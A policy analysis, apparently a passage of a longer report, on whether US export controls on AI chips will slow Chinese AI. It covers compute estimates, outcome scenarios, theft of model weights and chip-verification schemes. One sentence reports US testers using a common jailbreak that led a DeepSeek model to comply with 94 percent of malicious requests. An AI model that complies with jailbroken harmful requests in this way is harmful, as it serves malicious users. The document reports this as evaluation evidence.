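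People inside Chinese labs also say that compute limits their work. A reporter who visited several of the labs in spring 2026 concluded that shortages were holding back Chinese AI. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as China's entire AI industry. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening." Tang said this before Kimi K3 came out, and executives who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage. But Zhipu also had to turn away paying customers, which a company is unlikely to do just to make a political point.

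Open weights let Chinese models spread much further than Chinese computing power alone would allow. Once Moonshot publishes a model, an American company can run it on its own chips. CAISI, for example, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia H200s and B200s. According to the Asia Society commentary, Chinese open models account for nearly 30 percent of the world's use of open-source AI. But a developer may earn nothing when other companies run its model, and it still needs its own chips to sell a service.

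### Is enough compute for one leading model enough?

A country might need only enough chips for one lab to train a leading model, even if its rival has many more. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes this argument and compares it to nuclear deterrence, in which a country can be secure without matching its rival's arsenal. The paper projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. The largest American training cluster at the time had only about 100,000 chips, and CSIS thought China could gather that many in one place. It thought China might also keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000–500,000 chips.

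If CSIS is right, controls that reduce China's total compute could still fail to stop its best lab, because Beijing could give that lab priority over chatbots and video apps. Beijing has been building a national network to pool computing power, with a target of 300 quintillion operations per second by 2025. But pooling scattered data centers helps much more with separate jobs than with one large training run.

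The argument has since become harder to sustain. Huawei's campus at Horinger is close in computing power to the cluster that CSIS used as its benchmark, but the largest American site now has about 14 times as much. Until November, Chinese labs could make up some of the difference by renting computing power abroad.

CSIS expects the approach to fail in the long run, because a leading model could need millions of chips by 2030. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of developing the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If the 100,000-chip cluster doubled in computing power every ten months, it would equal 6.4 million of the same chips after five years. One lab would then need a third to a half of Huawei's 2030 output in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. A determined government could arrange that, but everyone else would have far fewer chips.

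Labs also need computing power for more than the final training run. Epoch AI reports that AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments that help researchers design the next model. A lab with only enough chips for one run would have to guess at the design, and a failed run could set it back by months.

### Why total compute may count for more

Total compute matters more as inference grows, because a lab whose model matches an American one in tests may still have to charge more, answer more slowly or turn customers away if it has too little compute. The Asia Society commentary's main argument against selling the H200 is that Chinese companies could use large numbers of older chips to serve customers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Latin America, even if those chips were too slow for training the best models.

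AI research itself may come to depend on computing power. Suppose two labs have AI systems that are equally good at research, and each copy needs ten chips to run. A lab with 500,000 spare chips could run 50,000 copies, while a lab with 50,000 could run 5,000. Ten times as many copies would not make progress ten times as fast, because they would sometimes duplicate each other's work and need more chips for their experiments. If the speed of research grew with the square root of the number of copies, the larger lab would advance about three times as fast.

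The lag would then grow each year, as long as the larger lab kept its discoveries secret. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that using AI to speed up research brought gains that were perhaps noticeable but did not yet change the competition. It expected this to change within a few years, and thought the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

Better AI could also help a lab with few chips get more out of them. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of writing the low-level code that makes a chip run efficiently. If a lab used such a model to get 30 percent more work from its hardware, the effect would be the same as buying 30 percent more chips. But American labs can make the same improvement, and they would gain much more computing power from it because they have many more chips.

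## What follows if restriction succeeds, and if it fails?

Restriction succeeds if Chinese companies end up with much less computing power and their AI falls further behind as a result. Washington could limit their computing power without widening the gap in AI, because better methods and copied models can make up for missing chips. It could also fail to limit their computing power at all, if chips keep reaching China despite the controls, Chinese factories replace them, or Washington trades the controls away. The two governments might instead agree that China gets chips and accepts limits that inspectors can check.

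| Outcome | What would have to be true | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| China gets less compute and falls further behind | Compute sets the pace of AI, and Chinese labs cannot make up for it by copying American models | The lag on private tests grows beyond a year |
| China gets less compute, but its AI keeps up or spreads widely | Better methods and cheap open models matter more than the number of chips | The lag is still four to eight months after a year of strict enforcement |
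| Chips keep leaking in | Smugglers and shell companies adapt faster than BIS | Prices of banned Nvidia chips in China fall toward the manufacturer's price |
| China replaces American chips | Chinese factories solve their problems with memory and lithography | Chinese labs train on Huawei's chips even when they could get Nvidia's |
| Washington retreats | Minerals and trade matter more to Washington than its lead in AI | BIS licenses Blackwell chips for China |
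| China gets chips in return for verified limits | Both governments accept inspectors, and China still needs the chips | The two governments exchange lists of their large data centers |

### If China falls further behind

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, gives the most detailed picture of success. It describes two possible versions of the year 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming the economy and the military balance. In the better one, Washington has cut off China's use of smuggling, foreign data centers and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and also wants Washington to promote exports of American AI, so the policies it recommends would probably bring it customers.

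A rough calculation supports the figure of 12 to 24 months. Most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind now. Doubling the gap in compute, as strict enforcement might do by 2027, would add about three to eight months. Ending distillation would add another five to 12, if distillation is worth as much as tripling a lab's compute. The total is 12 to 28 months. For the gap to grow that much, Washington would have to cut off China's access to foreign compute and end distillation almost completely, and China's own chip output would have to stay small.

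The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI, argues that compute decides the AI race. It estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent. Yet in its scenario China stays only three to six months behind through 2028, because the outcome depends on how much compute a single project can use. China puts 10 percent of the world's compute into one national project, while American companies keep competing with one another and the largest has 15 to 20 percent. So although the United States starts with a fivefold lead in chips, its leading project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as China's.

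China might make up the difference with better researchers. AI Futures doubts it, because methods leak quickly from lab to lab and researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model, adding a thousand times as many researchers, all of them AI systems as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25-fold. It concludes that two to four times as much human talent would barely help China. That seems too strong, because if returns diminished at the same rate at every scale, four times as many researchers would nearly double the pace of progress.

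The argument also depends on timing. AI Futures expected the crucial period to come in 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chip factories were still far behind. It accepts that China would be in a strong position if it came in the 2030s.

### What a longer lead would be worth

Anthropic claims that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly and make governments afraid to regulate. A longer lead would give American labs more time for safety work. If they were 18 months ahead, they could spend six months on it and still lead by a year, but the same delay would put them behind if their lead were only four months.

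Scher and Thiergart (2024) add in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the United States might not need an international agreement if it kept its lead. With strong export controls and well-protected model weights, it could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a few years.

Even with a lead over China, American labs would not necessarily slow down, because their closest competitors are one another. The lead would make it safer for the US government to slow them down, but the government would still have to pass laws to do so.

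Anthropic also points to weak safety practices in China. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about powerful Chinese models, but they don't show that falling further behind would make Chinese labs more careful. A lab trying to catch up might test even less.

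The third claimed gain is bargaining power. Anthropic expects a large lead to help Washington win Beijing's cooperation on AI rules, trade and other disputes, and says talks on AI safety go best from a position of strength. But a country far ahead has less reason to accept limits on itself, and the country behind may suspect that any limits would keep it behind permanently. Washington would also need something to offer, so its lead would be hard to turn into a bargain if it had ruled out selling chips, renting them out or sharing its models.

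The ChinAI newsletter issue *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence." The estimates of compute and model quality support Anthropic's position more often than that accusation suggests. Anthropic's choice of scenarios is easier to criticize, since neither includes a war over Taiwan or a deal that trades chips for limits.

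### Theft, retaliation and unchecked power

A lab that cannot get enough chips has more to gain from stealing a finished model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. A thief could copy them in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit connection. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a handful.

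Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company yet had security good enough to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign government. In the AI Futures scenario, China steals methods and weights, though it never quite catches up. Export controls would still limit what a thief could do with a stolen model, because serving millions of users or running thousands of copies on research would take many chips. But they would not stop a small team from using the model to break into computer networks.

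According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. Anthropic's account suggests that these campaigns mostly involved distillation. Stealing the weights would be more serious, because the thief would get the whole model at once.

Beijing could also respond to effective controls by withholding minerals. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* proposes that the United States and its allies agree in advance on punitive tariffs that would take effect automatically if China did so. This threat would be more credible than a promise to consult after shortages began, but it requires joint action from governments that are in trade disputes with Washington.

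Success would also concentrate a great deal of power. In Anthropic's scenario, a few labs, all American, build the best models. Anthropic argues that elected governments should set the rules for AI, which is a good reason to prefer Washington to Beijing. But that argument is less reassuring to people in other democracies, who cannot vote in American elections. When Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, customers in allied countries lost access too.

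America's allies would keep some power, because Washington cannot maintain the lead without Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory chips. Their companies could also turn to open models. Rhodium Group reports that the June shutdown made such models more attractive. Many of the best are Chinese, so each time Washington uses its power over American models, it may send customers to Chinese competitors.

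### Would China's need for Taiwanese chips prevent a war?

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. One argument against export controls is that China is less likely to attack the island while Chinese companies need chips made there, so cutting off the supply would remove that restraint.

The logic is sound, but the effect is probably small. Export controls cover only the most powerful chips, which Belfield and colleagues estimated to be fewer than one in 400,000 chips. China can still buy ordinary Taiwanese chips for its phones and cars. A war would cut off those chips and much of China's other foreign trade, and losing AI chips as well would add only a little to the damage. TSMC also makes the H200s that Beijing has mostly refused to let in, which suggests that Beijing places limited value on a steady supply.

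A more serious worry is that a war might hurt American AI much more than Chinese AI. If fighting destroyed TSMC's factories after China had stopped relying on them, Nvidia would lose most of its production while Huawei kept its own. But the chips already in data centers would keep working. American companies owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and China had about 1.8 million inside the country. If American companies had added no more chips after that, Huawei would have needed almost 14 years at its 2026 rate of production to close the gap.

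The calculation changes if Chinese production grows. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone. With that much output, a country could within a few years overtake a rival that was getting no new chips. This particular temptation would be strongest if China could make its own chips while the United States still depended on Taiwan. It arises more if restriction fails than if it succeeds, and Washington could reduce it by having more of its chips made outside Taiwan.

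Successful restriction creates a different danger, which is that China's leaders might attack if they came to believe the American lead was about to become permanent. Anthropic expects an overwhelming AI advantage to deter aggression. That may be true once the United States has the advantage, but a rival has the most reason to attack in the years before then. The danger grows if both governments accept that compute decides the race. A reader commenting on the AI Futures post asked why the scenario left out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, after which "all bets would be off."

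Beijing can also seek concessions over Taiwan without a war. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, noted in September that President Trump had called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip." A White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion. If Washington is willing to bargain over Taiwan's defenses, China could try to use its leverage from minerals to weaken them, putting at risk the factories the American lead depends on.

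### If China has fewer chips but its AI spreads anyway

The US could keep chips out of China and still do little to slow Chinese AI. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a factor of 60, doubling the gap in compute would set China back by only two months.

China could also fall behind in building the best models but do better at putting good ones to use. Rhodium Group describes a government plan for AI agents, devices and applications to reach 70 percent of the Chinese economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2029. The targets are vague, but factories and hospitals can gain a lot from models several months old. Anthropic accepts that faster adoption might outweigh having weaker models.

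*China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay by Di Dongsheng, sets out how China might do this abroad. Di is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets government officials, but the essay is not official policy. He compares the American approach to a search for immortality, in which companies pour money into general models and wait for a sudden leap to godlike ability. He likens Chinese AI to a skilled craftsman who improves one job at a time in mines, ports and workshops.

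Di wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, including driverless cars, household robots, medical systems and even military systems. Di says Chinese companies should give models away and sell the rest cheaply, "even at a loss if necessary," and likens this to Mao Zedong's strategy of winning the countryside before the cities. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and Di expects AI to improve fastest in the country that gets their data and money.

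But giving models away works against Di's larger aim. A Brazilian company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers sends China neither data nor money. Connected cars and robots would be more useful to Beijing because they can send data back to China and need parts and updates, but they are also easier for other governments to ban. Rhodium Group recommends that the United States and its allies agree on security standards that would keep Chinese equipment out of their most important networks.

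Beijing has made a start, forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). The number of partnerships is a poor guide to how much Chinese AI those countries will use. Di also predicted that America's AI boom would end in a crash before 2030 and doubted that general models would ever reach the abilities their makers hoped for. The models' rapid progress since then has made that doubt a weaker basis for Chinese strategy.

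### If chips keep leaking in

In Anthropic's second scenario, the conditions of 2026 largely continue. Chinese labs still smuggle and rent American chips, distill American models and use those models in their own research. Their own models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster than the United States adopts American ones. Chinese military hackers reach more of the systems that run power, water and communications abroad, and democracies get no security advantage from having developed the technology first.

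The last point is probably too pessimistic, judging by Anthropic's own evidence. In April 2026 it gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Firefox's developers then fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had in an average month of 2025. At that rate, they would do ten years of ordinary bug fixing in six months, though they would presumably start to run out of bugs before then.

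Even a lead of a few months can therefore be valuable to an organization that acts quickly. A small hospital or water company may take years to install the fixes, and would be safer if attackers had to wait longer for a comparable model. The harm from leakage depends partly on how fast such organizations can improve their defenses, which the US government can influence without interfering in the chip trade.

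### If a Chinese supply chain sells to the world

The Brookings commentary attributes Huawei's growth to chip scarcity. It argues that if other countries came to rely on all-Huawei AI systems, the United States would have lost the global race, however strong its chip industry was at home.

Anthropic expects a similar outcome in its second scenario but attributes it to the opposite policy. In that scenario, Huawei and Alibaba data centers running on older Chinese chips spread through poorer countries. China can spare these chips because licensed, smuggled or rented American chips meet much of its demand at home.

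For the next few years, Anthropic's explanation fits the numbers better. Huawei cannot meet demand in China, but a million imported H200s could in principle replace its entire 2026 output, freeing those chips for export. Keeping American chips out of China therefore makes it harder for Huawei to supply buyers abroad.

The Brookings argument concerns a longer period. Selling American chips would keep Huawei from becoming a major exporter only if the sales led Beijing to invest less, but Beijing kept investing while China was buying H20s. Rhodium Group also expects China to pursue self-sufficiency no matter how quickly the United States and its allies restrict their exports.

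Di expected China to go on the offensive in chips within five years. Current production forecasts make that unlikely on a world scale by 2030, but a supplier doesn't have to match Nvidia to win customers who want cheap chips that are good enough. Chinese chipmakers could also sell abroad without catching up in training, because most foreign buyers want to run models rather than develop them.

### If Washington gives up its own controls

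Rhodium Group's worst case for 2035, which it calls "Game Over," begins with China using its minerals to win concessions from Washington. American technology companies then lobby against the main export controls, believing that access to China will protect their market position. Some chip and equipment makers sell more for a while. Allied governments tire of enforcing the rules and relax their licensing, and Chinese manufacturers gradually take over the market. By 2035, China has lithography machines comparable to ASML's extreme ultraviolet models.

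By then the United States has also turned inward after military commitments elsewhere, leaving Taiwan, Japan and South Korea largely to defend themselves. The scenario is a warning rather than a forecast, and it combines many failures that need not happen together. But its first steps resemble the bargaining over minerals in 2025.

In late 2026 policy is moving the other way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and credited Trump with a "very firm line," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The ban on Blackwell sales now before Congress would make a sudden retreat harder, but also remove something Washington could offer in a negotiation.

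### What would the United States have lost by trying?

The most visible cost of restriction is lost sales. The H200s that Chinese companies had ordered by January 2026 would have been worth at least $54 billion, half of what Nvidia earned from data centers in one recent quarter. Nvidia actually loses less than that while chips are scarce, because it can sell most of what it makes to other customers. The loss would grow in a slump, when Chinese customers might be the only ones still buying.

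Enforcement costs little by comparison. AI Futures estimated BIS's whole annual budget at about $200 million and thought a few hundred million more would make a decisive difference. The controls also cost allied machine makers some of their Chinese business, and Washington has used up goodwill by asking their governments to accept this.

The hardest loss to measure is how much restriction speeds up Chinese suppliers. China was already trying to replace foreign chips, so the controls are responsible only for the extra speed. Suppose China would have become self-sufficient in 2037 without any controls and does so in 2033 because of them. The United States then loses four years of sales and influence, but it has limited China's compute for the decade before. Controls on chipmaking machines may instead delay self-sufficiency. AI Futures thought that weak enforcement would let China make large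 numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, while strict enforcement that included equipment could delay independence until the late 2030s.

Whether restriction was worth the loss of US influence over China's chip supply depends on when AI has its largest effects. If the most important advances come before 2030, controls that fail in 2033 will still have limited China's computing power when it mattered most. If they come later, the United States will have given up that influence too early.

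### Trading chips for verified limits

Washington could also offer countries access to chips in exchange for regulating AI. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import large numbers of the best AI chips only if it regulated its largest training runs and let an international agency check that it did. The proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they accept inspections and do not build nuclear weapons.

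Belfield thinks AI chips may be easier to control than nuclear materials. Six to 59 manufacturers make each of the main controlled nuclear goods, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to ignore an agreement for long.

The plan has four stages:

1. Manufacturers give every advanced chip a unique number, and sellers report each transfer to a registry. Six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, could supply enough information to start it.
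2. Each owner becomes responsible for the chips it holds, and inspectors check a random sample.
3. New chips come with security features. One version would slow down or stop working unless it kept receiving a signed approval. Another would start a large training run only after several parties had agreed.
4. Members refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that do not accept the agency's inspections.

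If a chip needed continuing approval, its seller would have the same power over it after the sale that a cloud company has over a chip it rents out. China would probably refuse such chips for that reason. It might find shared approval more acceptable, but only if it also had a say over American training runs, which the United States would find hard to accept.

Belfield also expects the objection that the agreement would divide the world into countries that may have the best chips and countries that may not, as the nuclear treaty does with weapons. Another objection is that it would encourage smuggling and efforts to do without the chips, but the existing controls already do that. Under the agreement, China would at least know what it could do to get better chips.

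### What inspectors could check

A limit on training compute is easier to verify than a limit on what a model can do. Several governments have used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for extra scrutiny. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would reach it in about a month:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

A data center with 760 H100s would need more than ten years, so inspectors can concentrate on large sites first.

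Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The operator could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check the record. To do this, they would need a data center that both governments trusted with company secrets, and none exists.

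A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could serve customers but could hardly take part in a large training run. Suppose a group of 128 chips has fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. If the group produces 100,000 tokens a second, it sends out about 0.4 megabytes a second. To train a trillion-parameter model with other groups, it might have to exchange a terabyte of updates at a time, which would take 29 days at that rate.

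However, developers are learning to train with far less communication, which would weaken the method. Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit on training. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, after two years a lab at the limit could train a model that would once have needed nine times as much compute. Barnett therefore expects that governments would have to lower the limit over time and restrict some AI research. Checking that another country's researchers had stopped working on a subject would be much harder than counting its chips.

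An agreement reached too late might also fail. Once a lab has trained a dangerous model, it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. And inspectors cannot easily find smuggled chips, which usually have no sales records. Barnett recommends that small buyers rent computing power instead of owning chips, since this would keep most chips in large data centers that governments can find. Washington has a similar reason to license some Chinese rentals, since inspectors could monitor a Chinese lab renting chips in a registered Malaysian data center more easily than one running smuggled chips in China.

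Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep mistrust, which set a precedent for intrusive inspection between rivals. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the technical methods for verifying an AI agreement needed years of development, but that physical access could often take their place. The main obstacle to an early agreement is therefore political.

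### The US–China talks of 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but neither has publicly offered to trade chips for limits on AI. Trump and Xi discussed safeguards in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, officials proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The talks went ahead while Trump was rejecting such safeguards in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

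After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. They did not say which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," but the Chinese statement used the term "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

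The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after BIS issued its rule on remote access. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the two had agreed a human must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

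That promise would be much harder to verify than a limit on training. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but cannot tell whether an officer thought about a target or just approved what the software suggested. The incident channel is more practical, since it needs no inspections and could help prevent a misunderstanding during a cyberattack. It could also give officials experience sharing information, which Barnett considers a first step toward verification.

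Bessent described the chip restrictions as a separate matter that Washington had decided on its own. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may decide on tariffs. Offering chips in exchange for inspections would be a sharp change from the talks so far.

### Why the offer loses value

Such a bargain depends on China wanting American chips, and it will want them less as its own production grows. In 2026, a million H200s would more than double the new computing power that China gets from Huawei. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, the same number of H200s would add only 6 to 8 percent. To double the supply in that scenario, Washington would have to offer 12 to 18 times as many chips, which would give China much more computing power to misuse if the agreement broke down.

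Verification would become harder too. Belfield's registry works because the countries behind the agreement make all the best chips and can number each one at the factory. Chips from Chinese factories would enter the registry only if Beijing reported them. Inspectors would have to visit Chinese chip plants as well as data centers, and Beijing would need a reason to let them in.

Washington may also become less interested in a bargain if its restrictions succeed. A government that expects to be two years ahead by 2028 has little reason to sell chips to its rival or open its own data centers to inspectors. The best time for a bargain is while China still needs the chips and the United States still worries that China might catch up, as is the case at the end of 2026.

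China could agree to limits even after it no longer needed American chips, but the agreement would have to resemble START more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with each country accepting limits because the other did. The United States would then have to restrain its own AI companies, which it has not offered to do.
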